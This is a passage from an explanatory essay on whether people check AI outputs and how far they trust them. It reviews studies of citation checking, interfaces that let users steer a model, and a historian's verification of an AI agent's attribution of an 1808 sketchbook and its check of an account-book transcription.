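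Experts also do not always notice when the evidence is poor. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, doctors' satisfaction with AI answers to medical questions was unrelated to the measured quality of the citations.

The closest professional equivalent to the CSIRO task comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers extract the same details from many medical studies. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods in six reviews already under way. Either Claude extracted the data and a reviewer verified it, or people did all the work. The data were 91 per cent accurate with Claude and 89 per cent without, and Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

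Professionals can therefore check a model's extractions without lowering the quality of the data, at least on this kind of material. The published averages don't show how many of Claude's mistakes the reviewers caught, or whether passages or explanations would have helped them catch more. The most common error with both methods was a missing item, but the CSIRO experiment tested false answers, not incomplete ones.

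## PaperTrail: researchers trusted the text less but edited it no more

The CSIRO results cover only people who looked at the evidence, but researchers can ignore it in their own work. PaperTrail, a system that developers at the University of Minnesota and NASA described in February 2026, makes the evidence much harder to overlook. It breaks an AI's answer and the papers behind it into separate claims and shows which ones match. The researchers who tried it trusted the AI less but left about as much of its text unchanged.

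### Matching an answer to its sources, claim by claim

An ordinary citation points to a paper or a passage, and the reader has to work out which part of a sentence it supports. It also doesn't show what the answer leaves out. PaperTrail addresses both problems in three steps.

Before anyone asks a question, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) lists the claims in each paragraph of the source papers. Each claim has to make sense on its own and be checkable. The software then searches the paper for sentences with a similar meaning and stores them as the claim's evidence.

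When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer in the usual way, and a second divides that answer into claims and evidence. The software then identifies which claims in the papers are relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with the claims in the answer.

Suppose someone asks about a plan for a base on Mars, and the answer is that it would house 50 people and cost less than earlier plans. The paper gives the figure, so that claim appears on a teal card with the supporting passage. Nothing in the papers resembles the evidence for the lower cost, so the software marks the cost claim as possibly unsupported. A red card lists the paper's timetable for building the base, which is relevant but missing from the answer. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer includes.

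Unlike the links in the Havana database, the red cards start from the source, so they can reveal omissions. But they can only show claims that the software has extracted from a paper, and in a test on 50 biomedical abstracts it found 88 per cent of the claims that people had marked. Users also can't easily tell whether a flagged claim is the AI's mistake or the software missed the passage that supports it.

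### Editing a draft about Mars

*PaperTrail* reports a test with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Gemini wrote two drafts of about 300 words, and each participant edited both. The first draft compared four papers on exploring Mars. The second defended one of those papers against likely criticism, as if the participant had written it. None of the participants knew the papers well. The team suggested they spend about 20 minutes on each draft.

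Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other, in varying order, so the team could compare each person's results under both conditions. With ordinary citations, clicking a highlighted sentence in the AI's answer showed the matching passage from a paper.

The team measured reliance by how much of the draft survived, ignoring common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (words changed / words in the longer version)

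If a draft has 200 words that count and someone replaces 50 of them, reliance is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75.

| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 1.5% |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 31% |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 53% |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 2.6% |
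| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | 14% |

Only the differences in trust and usability are unlikely to be chance.

### Was the lower trust warranted?

People lost some of their trust in the AI and still left most of its text alone, which looks like over-reliance, but we can't be sure because the team did not assess the quality of the edited texts. We don't know how many mistakes the drafts contained or how many survived. Someone who rewrites half of a 200-word draft for style but misses its only wrong figure has a reliance of 0.5, compared with 0.995 for someone who corrects only that figure. PaperTrail could therefore have led to better edits without leading to more of them. The team also notes that participants may have left sentences alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to any problem.

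The fall in trust is hard to interpret too. The same AI answered questions in both conditions, so it had not become less reliable. Participants may have trusted it too much with ordinary citations and judged it more accurately with PaperTrail, or PaperTrail's clumsier interface may have lowered their trust. With both interfaces, people who found the system easier to use also trusted the AI more (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73), and the team acknowledges that participants may not have separated their opinion of the AI from their opinion of the interface.

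PaperTrail may have changed how people decided what to edit. Participants who trusted the AI more edited less when they had ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57 between trust and reliance), but the correlation was only 0.06 with PaperTrail. They may have responded to particular cards instead of their general impression of the AI, or they may have run out of time whatever they thought of the AI.

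### Why they didn't check more

More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, which another participant called "excruciatingly slow". Others found the display cluttered on a laptop, with small windows that showed a line or two at a time. One participant had not read any of the papers and did not believe everything the AI produced, but considered its output "close enough to complete the task at hand".

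Some of this reflects the experimental setting, where nobody's reputation depended on a paragraph about Mars. A historian would probably take more care over a chapter. But the published results may also make the participants look more diligent than they were, because the team excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study. Some of those excluded had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the interface's features. In ordinary work, nobody would catch their mistakes.

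Lack of time affects professional checking too. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 researchers with peer-review experience about checking whether a manuscript's citations support its claims. Lack of time was a problem for 178 of them, and 128 had trouble finding the exact statement in the cited work. PaperTrail can find the statement, but it also gives them more to read.

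### Citations that had nothing to do with the answer

A simpler display can have the opposite effect on trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the team cut longer ones to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five.

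For about half of those who saw citations, the software searched Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and cited the top results. The rest saw citations to pages picked at random from searches for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon could cite a page about mortgages. Both groups saw the citations as small numbers in brackets and had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address.

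Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10 per cent, and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. Those who did check tended to trust the answer less. Average trust was 7.55 when people checked random citations and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance, so random citations seem to stop raising trust once someone checks them.

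Ding and colleagues think people check citations when they already have doubts. Finding an irrelevant citation could also cause the doubt. But checking was still associated with lower trust after the team accounted for whether the citations were random, so irrelevant citations probably don't explain the whole association. Because participants chose what to check, the experiment can't show whether the doubt or the checking came first.

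Another limit of the experiment is that even the people who "checked" did not compare the answer with any evidence, because moving the mouse over a number showed only where a page was, not what was on it. The team also didn't record whether the answers were correct. Still, the random citations can't have justified any extra trust, because they were unrelated to the answer.

### Which claims people choose to check

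Professionals who use citations in their work describe more careful habits. AVA is a chatbot that bases its answers on over 4,000 World Bank reports, links to the exact page and highlights the relevant text. It declines to answer when it can't find enough evidence. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues followed more than 2,200 people working on policy and development in 116 countries as they used it, and interviewed 20 of them.

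Seventeen of the 20 researchers rated checking citations five out of five for usefulness, and the other three rated it four. They said they checked selectively, usually when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. None reported finding a citation that did not match its claim.

How encouraging this is depends on how many citations they opened. If they had opened 300 between them and found nothing wrong, the true rate of mismatches among citations like those would probably be below 1 per cent, but if they had opened only 20, it could be as high as 14 per cent. Karnatak and colleagues analysed logs of people's questions and the number of citations in each answer, but their main results do not include how often people opened a citation.

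Several interviewees trusted AVA because they already trusted the World Bank, and one said that it "does not fabricate". The Bank's reputation is a reason to believe its reports, but it doesn't show that a model has summarised them correctly. The team, which includes World Bank staff, warns that people may stop checking a system because it is usually right.

The interviewees also said that page-level citations saved them time. But in a randomised comparison within the same project, people offered access to AVA reported no greater time savings from AI than people on a waiting list. The users who found AVA most helpful may have been more likely to volunteer for interviews.

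In 12 interviews, Fang and colleagues found that peer reviewers were also selective, looking most closely at citations that supported the main argument, such as those establishing a gap in earlier research. They tended to skip background citations, especially if the surrounding text seemed reasonable. In the survey, researchers also reported checking citations for methods more widely than those for background.

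### Real sources that don't support the claim

A claim in the background section can still do harm. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter stating that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotic drugs if they had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 review found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Anyone who checked only that the letter existed would have found nothing wrong.

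AI tools make the same kind of mistake. Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers, including a historian of industrial labour, to think aloud while exploring literature with tools such as Elicit, which summarises papers. A neuroscientist who had caught ChatGPT inventing references had also noticed a subtler problem: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

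Eight of the 15 researchers checked details by hand, often rechecking the same names, dates and citations. Such checks can expose an invented reference, but someone has to read a real source to find out whether it is relevant. All 15 also used cues such as whether they knew the authors. The labour historian recognised the key figures in her field. This is a quick way to decide which papers deserve attention, but a respected historian's name beside a claim doesn't show that the historian made it. Researchers also can't use this cue in an unfamiliar field, where they most need help.

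### Checkpoints that a click can satisfy

CoSLR, a system for reviewing research literature, has checkpoints where the user must approve the search terms, choose the papers and validate the final report. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 students, researchers and professionals to try it for about 15 minutes, then rate from 1 to 5 how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

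Twenty-two people answered 4 or 5, another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 answered 1 or 2. People who identified as researchers gave high ratings less often than the others (30 per cent against 43.5 per cent), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept the output unchecked. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they asked participants about trust, not about what they would do. PaperTrail's participants trusted the text less but didn't edit it more, so some CoSLR users who trust the output might still check it, and some sceptical users might not.

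Regardless of the survey results, the team points out that a user can pass a checkpoint with a single click, and the record will then show human approval whether or not anybody read the text. They suggest requiring more at the riskiest stages, such as opening a cited source or confirming particular claims against the evidence. This might annoy people. Earlier research they cite found that forcing users to think reduced over-reliance, but users considered such designs less useful.

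### A sensible economy or false reassurance?

Nobody can check everything, so selective checking may be the best use of the time available. Suppose an AI's report contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and a historian has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would catch two errors on average, while checking the 20 most surprising claims would catch six if six of the errors were among them.

But language models tend to make mistakes that look probable, as when all three of Humphries's models turned "Mooss" into "Moose". If only one of the ten errors looks surprising, checking the surprising claims will catch only that one, which is worse than picking at random. So the habits that AVA's users described make sense only if errors tend to look odd, and we can't learn from the interviews whether errors do. The historian could guard against this by choosing some of her 20 claims at random.

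Citations may make people trust claims they never check. The random-citation experiment supports this directly, since trust rose with citations that most participants ignored. PaperTrail's more detailed display, however, lowered trust. One likely reason is that its red cards show a problem at once, while readers have to open a bracketed citation to find out whether the source is good or bad. If so, the risk of false reassurance is greatest with the plain links that most AI tools use.

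Both accounts may be true of the same researcher, who could sensibly open the sources for a few important figures and feel more confident about the rest because they have links.

### What clicks and missed errors would show

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know which sources people open and which errors they miss. *PaperTrail* counted clicks and Ding and colleagues counted checks, but neither study counted errors.

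An experiment could plant 20 wrong claims in a longer text and give it to two groups, one with working citations and one with none. Suppose the group without citations accepts ten of the wrong claims. People in the other group open the sources for four of the wrong claims and catch all four. The results for the remaining 16 then depend on whether the citations are reassuring:

| | Wrong claims caught by opening the source | Wrong claims accepted |
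|---|---|---|
| No citations | 0 | 10 of 20 |
| Citations, no false reassurance | 4 | 8 of 20 |
| Citations, with false reassurance | 4 | 12 of 20 |

In the second row, people accept half of the wrong claims whose sources they don't open, just as they would without citations. In the third, they accept three-quarters of those claims and end up worse off than the group with no citations, even though they found an error every time they opened a source. The clicks are identical in both rows, so nobody could detect the harm from a log of clicks alone.

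People may also open sources mainly for claims they would have rejected anyway, which would make citations look more useful than they are. A third group could get the same references in plain text, with no way to open them. If this group accepted more wrong claims than the group with no citations, the mere appearance of a source would be causing the additional errors.

The planted errors would have to include plausible claims as well as surprising ones, and citations of real sources that don't support the text. The software should record whether people reached the relevant passage and how long they spent there, since people can click on a source without reading it, just as they can approve work at one of CoSLR's checkpoints without checking it. Historians would also need their own material and enough time to check it properly, because PaperTrail's participants had neither.

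## Pathologists and others who can adjust the model: does steering earn trust?

Source links and citations help people check an answer a model has already produced. Steering lets them change the model's inputs or criteria and see what happens. The historians who tried CohortVA liked working this way, but nobody counted the mistakes they caught. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) measured both trust and accuracy when pathologists had tools for steering an image search.

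### Searching for similar tissue

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, often to diagnose cancer. When they are unsure, they may look for similar images in textbooks or online. Cai and colleagues at Google built a search tool called SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which finds similar images from past patients and shows their diagnoses. Like Aeneas, it compares embeddings from a neural network (here, lists of 128 numbers), and it returns the images whose embeddings are closest to that of the new patient's image.

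The closest images aren't always the most useful, because a pathologist may care about one small gland when the network has mainly matched the tissue around it. The team worked with three pathologists for several months and designed three tools to deal with this. Pathologists can crop the image to the gland and search again. They can mark a few good results, and SMILY will average the embeddings of those images and search for similar ones. They can also move a slider to get results with more or less of a feature, such as fused glands, which help distinguish grade 3 prostate cancer from the more serious grade 4.

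To make a slider, the team needed pathologists to label images that did or didn't contain the feature. About 20 labels were nearly as good as the full set. A simple classifier then found the direction in which the embeddings of the two groups differed, and the slider moves the search in that direction:

new search point = image's embedding + slider setting × direction

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, (2, 5), and the direction for fused glands was (4, −2). A slider setting of 0.5 would move the search to (4, 4), and SMILY would return the images nearest to that point without changing the network.

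The tools made the features that pathologists requested more prominent in the search results. Two pathologists, who didn't know which results came from a steered search, rated how strongly the requested feature appeared on a scale from 1 to 7. The sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4, cropping from 2.8 to 5.3, and marking examples from 2.8 to 4.6.

### More trust, but no clear change in accuracy

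Twelve pathologists, with an average of almost ten years' experience, then each diagnosed six images of prostate tissue on which other pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three of the images and, for the other three, a conventional interface that showed a ranked grid of similar images and had no steering tools. The team called the two systems "Version A" and "Version B" to avoid influencing the answers.

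| Average rating (1 to 7) | Conventional interface | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust: the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system's "benevolence" | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would continue using it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

These differences are all unlikely to be due to chance, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. The term "benevolence" comes from research on trust between people, where it means roughly that the other party has your interests at heart. Benevolence rose by 3.2 points and capability by 1.3, so being able to direct the search may have mattered to the pathologists at least as much as what the search could do.

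The pathologists' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two systems (p = 0.55), nor did their confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7). But the study produced only 36 diagnoses with each system, so even a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have looked like chance. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle effects would take a full clinical trial. The pathologists had some reason to trust the search more, since it found images they considered more useful, but we don't know whether those images led to better diagnoses.

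### Using the tools to question the model

When SMILY returned surprising images, the pathologists also used the tools to test their theories about what it had matched, rather than mainly to get better results. One wanted to cut a second gland out of the image to see whether that gland had caused the match.

Another pathologist kept getting images of PIN, an abnormal growth of cells that can precede cancer, and said, "Now I'm questioning myself." The search might have gone wrong, or it might have picked up something the pathologist had missed. To find out, pathologists removed whatever they thought was misleading the search and searched again. If the PIN images disappear when the pathologist crops out an irrelevant area, that area probably caused them. If they remain, the pathologist has a reason to look at the gland again.

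In the Sphaera project, historians could see which numbers had made two pages look similar. SMILY didn't show its users what had made two images look similar, so they had to work out what mattered by changing the search and watching the results.

Such tests can also mislead. At its highest setting, the slider for fused glands sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that look like very fused glands. A pathologist who didn't recognise the mix-up could draw the wrong conclusion about the patient or the model. Cai and colleagues recorded the pathologists' theories but did not measure how often those theories were right.

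### Two percentiles of control

People may also welcome control that teaches them nothing about the model. In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test. A student at the 80th percentile did better than about 80 per cent of the others. Participants and a statistical model had the same nine facts about each student, and participants learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They had to choose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

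32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues then varied the size of the permitted adjustment in an experiment with 816 online workers:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
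|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Even if someone adjusted every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 to about 15.5. That small gain can hardly explain why so many more people chose the model. The team concludes that people want some control over the result but don't necessarily need much.

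Relying on the model was sensible in this case. In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who used only their own forecasts in the final round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. The average error was 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted them by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely. People chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people the team offered limited adjustment also did better overall than those offered unlimited adjustment.

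Using a model more doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Of those who could overrule ten of the model's forecasts, 77 per cent chose to use it, compared with 47 per cent of those who could change none. Yet the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, partly because some people who chose the model then changed its forecasts considerably.

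### Correcting a model that never learned

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found the opposite in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 153 online workers 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, with boxes that a computer had supposedly drawn around people's faces. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes and made deliberate mistakes in 18 of the photographs.

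One group only said whether the boxes in each photograph were right. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and read in the instructions that the system would use their corrections. Between rounds, this group waited 45 seconds for a fake update. In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest.

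The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than the others did (p < 0.01 for both), whether or not it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember a mistake more easily when they have corrected it. Making corrections may also have annoyed the participants.

Participants noticed when the system got better or worse, but the change had no significant effect on their trust. Their response is partly defensible, because every version made 18 mistakes in total. But someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next 30 photographs should trust one that has reached 90 per cent accuracy more than one that has fallen to 70 per cent.

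The same team's follow-up makes the loss of trust look less certain. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, kept some of the original data and added new groups, with 107 people in total. This let them separate the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning. The belief made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. Their trust was not significantly lower, although the paper's abstract says it was.

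In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computing students, a system guessed whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks. It also listed the five words that had most influenced each guess, and some participants could change the list. Being able to change it had no significant effect on their trust. But in both experiments, people thought the system became more accurate over three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. This included people who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an update. The team suggests that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. If so, a historian who grows familiar with a model could wrongly think it has improved.

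Honeycutt and colleagues think people dislike fixing obvious errors but enjoy bringing a system closer to their own way of thinking. This would fit the SMILY results, since pathologists can reasonably differ about which images are similar. But the team did not test this factor on its own, and the studies also differ in other ways: the pathologists chose when to use the tools and saw the results change, while the people correcting boxes had no choice and saw no effect.

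### Steering a language model

Researchers usually steer a language model by rewriting its instructions. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026) observed 18 people doing this with AI4OSN, a tool for collecting and labelling posts from the social network X. Half of them had never done social media research. Each person chose a topic, labelled at least 25 posts as related or unrelated, and then wrote instructions for an AI labeller. They could compare its labels with their own and change their minds. The tool offered only GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models.

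Most participants wrote their instructions only once, often by adding their topic to a template. On average, they changed 16 per cent of the labels that the AI disputed. Their final labels still differed from the AI's on 52 per cent of posts, about as often as if one set of labels had been chosen at random from the two options. Some of this disagreement was due to poor instructions. One person had searched for posts about mental health but asked the AI for posts containing "funds", and another didn't ask for a relevance label at all.

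Some participants' opinions of the AI did not match these figures. One said its labels closely matched their own, although the labels differed on 81 per cent of that person's posts. Another was comfortable letting the AI do the labelling, despite disagreeing with it on 93 per cent of posts. Neither had changed any labels after seeing the AI's suggestions.

The participants also became more confident in their ability to label posts, with their average rating rising from 2.5 out of 5 before the session to 3.7 after it. Newcomers' ratings rose from 2.0 to 4.1, while experienced participants' ratings barely changed. Wang and colleagues had no independently checked labels, so they could not tell whether anyone's labelling had improved. They see the few changes and frequent disagreement as a sign that people kept control of their decisions, but someone who ignored many good suggestions would produce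 the same pattern.

Disagreement isn't a reliable sign of distrust either. *A Case Study of Using Analytic Provenance to Reconstruct User Trust* (Boukhelifa, Lutton and Bezerianos) examined the logs of 12 people who had steered a data-analysis tool by rating its charts from 1 to 5. It concluded that counting people's ratings and their disagreements with the tool was not enough to measure trust. One difficulty is that users also teach the tool by disagreeing with it, and they may do so because they expect it to learn.

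### When steering justifies trust

Steering can raise trust by improving the output, by revealing how the model behaves, or by giving people a feeling of control. Suppose a historian uses a model to find petitions about food prices, and has labelled 100 petitions by hand. The model gets 20 wrong. She tells it to include complaints about "the dearness of corn", and it then gets 8 wrong. She has good reason to trust it more. If the errors had risen to 30, she would have trusted it less.

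She then removes the town's name from ten petitions, and the model changes its answer for six of them. She has learned that the model relies on place names and may fail on petitions from other towns, though the test hasn't improved the output. She will probably trust the model less, but her trust will be better justified because it accounts for a real weakness.

A feeling of control doesn't depend on the output in this way. She might enjoy adjusting the instructions just as much if the changes made no difference or made the results worse. The feeling can still be useful if it leads people to use a model that someone else has shown to be better than they are, as it did with the student forecasts. But they can't tell from the feeling whether the model is better.

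With SMILY, all three effects could have raised trust at once. Cai and colleagues could have estimated the effect of control alone by giving another group of pathologists sliders that only reshuffled the results.

### Steering towards the expected answer

Steering can also make a model confirm what its user already believes. Suppose a pathologist suspects grade 4 cancer, and 6 of SMILY's first 15 results are grade 4. The pathologist moves the slider towards fused glands, a typical sign of grade 4, and the number rises to 12. The patient's tissue hasn't changed, so the six extra images are not evidence about the diagnosis.

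Some pathologists felt reassured when more images appeared in the category they expected. Another worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation into it". Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, though they found no sign that SMILY had made diagnoses worse.

Steering would have little point if experts didn't use their judgment. A pathologist who crops out a gland because it is irrelevant to the diagnosis is using medical knowledge, but one who crops it out because the search returned the wrong grade can no longer use the results to test the diagnosis.

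A historian who keeps rewriting a model's instructions faces the same problem. Suppose she expects complaints about food prices to have risen in the 1790s, when in fact they didn't, and each version of her instructions has a 5 per cent chance of showing a rise by mistake. If she tries ten versions and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one shows a rise is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

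Versions tested on the same petitions will share some mistakes, which lowers the figure. But if she chooses each change because it moves the result in the direction she expects, the figure could be much higher. In Baumann and colleagues' tests on social science data, some combination of model and prompt almost always produced a false finding, which suggests that the danger is real.

To guard against this, she could decide what counts as a complaint before she sees any trend, adjust the instructions on one set of petitions, and test the final version on another set she has already labelled by hand. The AI4OSN participants did part of this when they labelled their posts before seeing the AI's suggestions. SMILY's users could move the slider both ways and see whether the images still resembled the patient's tissue. Cai and colleagues also suggest that the software could list searches the user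 hasn't tried, or warn when an adjustment has added evidence for a diagnosis the user wasn't considering.

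## The anonymous 1808 sketchbook: checking an AI agent's discovery

In November 2026, Mark Humphries reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had proposed a name for the sketchbook's artist and pointed to an unread diary that should confirm it. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it planned and carried out a long search by itself. Historians who use a model to sort thousands of petitions can hold some back to test it, but asking who drew a particular sketchbook produces only one answer and there is no labelled set to test the model on, so the diary provided the test instead.

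### From a sketchbook to a name

Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, describes finding the sketchbook in 2022 in the catalogue of Yale's Beinecke Library. It records an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Drawings or watercolours fill 34 of its 84 pages, and some show places that were gone within a few years. Most have captions in distinctive handwriting, but only three are dated. Humphries had spent many hours trying to identify the artist, and expected the model to fail too.

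The model took 22 minutes and one second to name the Viscount of Chabot as the artist, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026). Chabot, whose full name was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, was a French aristocrat who had served in the British army and spent part of 1808 in Canada. The first clue came from the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a fur trader in Montreal, who wrote in his entry for 6 June 1808 that Chabot was leaving for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. The timing fits the sketchbook, in which a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, in what is now Ottawa, is dated 8 June.

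The evidence fits Chabot's two companions just as well. The sketchbook opens with the coast of Newfoundland seen from a ship, which suits a visitor from overseas, but this only made Chabot a plausible candidate. The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul mentioning Chabot's diary of the journey. The diary was on microfilm, with copies at Cleveland State University in the United States. The model predicted that the diary would prove the hypothesis, though it had not read it.

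### What the diary could have disproved

Humphries ordered reproductions of the diary, which has about 162 handwritten pages. He told reporters that the handwriting looked identical to the sketchbook's, though he is not a handwriting expert, according to Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026). The diary's dates and places also matched the sketchbook's. On 18 June, Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St Joseph, a British post on Lake Huron, wrote "I made a sketch", and described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

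The diary could have ruled Chabot out, either by being in different handwriting or by placing him in Montreal on a day when the artist was drawing a waterfall. The clues the model started with were a weaker test, because it had used them to choose him. Suppose there were 300 possible travellers, and each wrong one had a 1 per cent chance of matching the known dates. About three would match by chance, and a thorough search would find them. But a wrong candidate chosen this way would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing a new test of the same difficulty.

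A well-written argument with citations is weaker evidence still, as a standard formula for updating odds shows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if Chabot was the artist / chance of the evidence if he wasn't)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Chabot was the artist. If a model can produce a persuasive case 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong, reading one raises that probability to only 54 per cent. Now suppose his diary had a 50 per cent chance of describing one of the sketchbook's views if he was the artist, but a 0.5 per cent chance if he wasn't. Finding such an entry raises the probability to 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but such an entry would still be stronger evidence than the model's argument, because a model can argue well for a wrong answer and can't change what Chabot wrote in 1808.

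The handwriting comparison could be firmer, because Humphries knew whose hand he expected to see. It would help to have a specialist compare the captions with pages from several travellers' diaries, with the names removed. But the entry of 18 June is hard to explain unless Chabot was the artist.

Humphries also gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which named Chabot in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Both models were right, but only GPT-6.2 Astra gave Humphries a quick way to check the answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models often make the same errors and these two could search many of the same sources.

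### Two people had got there first

After publishing the result, Humphries heard from Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Ontario. Two years earlier, according to Humphries's *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot as the artist while working on an in-person-only exhibition. Zettek later found the diary as well. They had not published their findings or put them online.

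The model therefore had no published answer to copy, and Zettek and Patterson had reached theirs before the model existed. This makes their agreement much stronger evidence than agreement from a second chatbot. The two investigations weren't completely independent, because Humphries says they followed remarkably similar steps. If both relied on Frobisher's diary and Frobisher had written down the wrong name, both could have reached the wrong answer. The agreement mainly shows that the model's reasoning was sound, while Chabot's own diary tests the conclusion.

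Humphries had unknowingly prompted the museum's search. Few pictures of Fort St Joseph survive, and the sketchbook has one with many of the buildings labelled, so he told Parks Canada about it in December 2022 and sent a copy the following month. He didn't know who the artist was, so he could not have revealed the name.

Two people had already done what the model did, so the sequel also corrects Humphries's view in the first account that a human probably couldn't replicate it. He had looked for a problem with no solution online, but such a problem may already have been solved offline. An agent that searches the internet can't tell whether it has, so a historian with a new attribution should ask the relevant curators before announcing it.

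### An account book that checks itself

Sometimes a source contains information that can be used to check its transcription. Humphries also asked GPT-6.2 Astra to check a transcription of the Shipboy & Henry daybook, a merchant's record of daily transactions. The model compared the transcription's 8,002 rows with 353 images. It used the quantities, prices, subtotals and account totals to find mistakes, and corrected them within a few hours.

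Suppose a row reads "11 lb sugar at 1s 3d, 17s 6d". There were 12 pence in a shilling, so 11 pounds of sugar at 15 pence a pound would cost 165 pence, or 13s 9d, not 17s 6d. Fourteen pounds would cost 210 pence, which is 17s 6d, so the model can return to the image and check whether the 11 is really a 14. If the amounts on the page also add up to the written total, the 17s 6d is probably right.

This check works without a second model's reading of the handwriting. Even if three models all mistook a 4 for a 1, the multiplication would still come out wrong. The check can also reveal some omissions, which links from a database to its sources can't do. If the transcribed amounts come to five shillings less than the page total, the model may have skipped a row.

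Checking the arithmetic won't reveal that the model has misread a customer's name or turned "rum" into "ribbon", or that it has dropped an account along with its total. Clerks also made mistakes. If the merchant really charged 17s 6d for 11 pounds of sugar, changing the quantity to make the sum work would make the transcription wrong. The software should flag the row to be checked against the image, for the same reason that a transcriber should leave "Mooss" alone.

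Humphries found that GPT-6.2 Astra did the job more thoroughly than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. He also reports that it sometimes writes riddle-like answers that seem wrong at first but are technically correct, and that "the underlying work product is always sound." This remark expresses his trust rather than a measured error rate, but it suggests that a historian who judged the model by its prose might reject good work. Waddington had the opposite problem with ChatGPT's confident tone.

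### Which historical questions have a test

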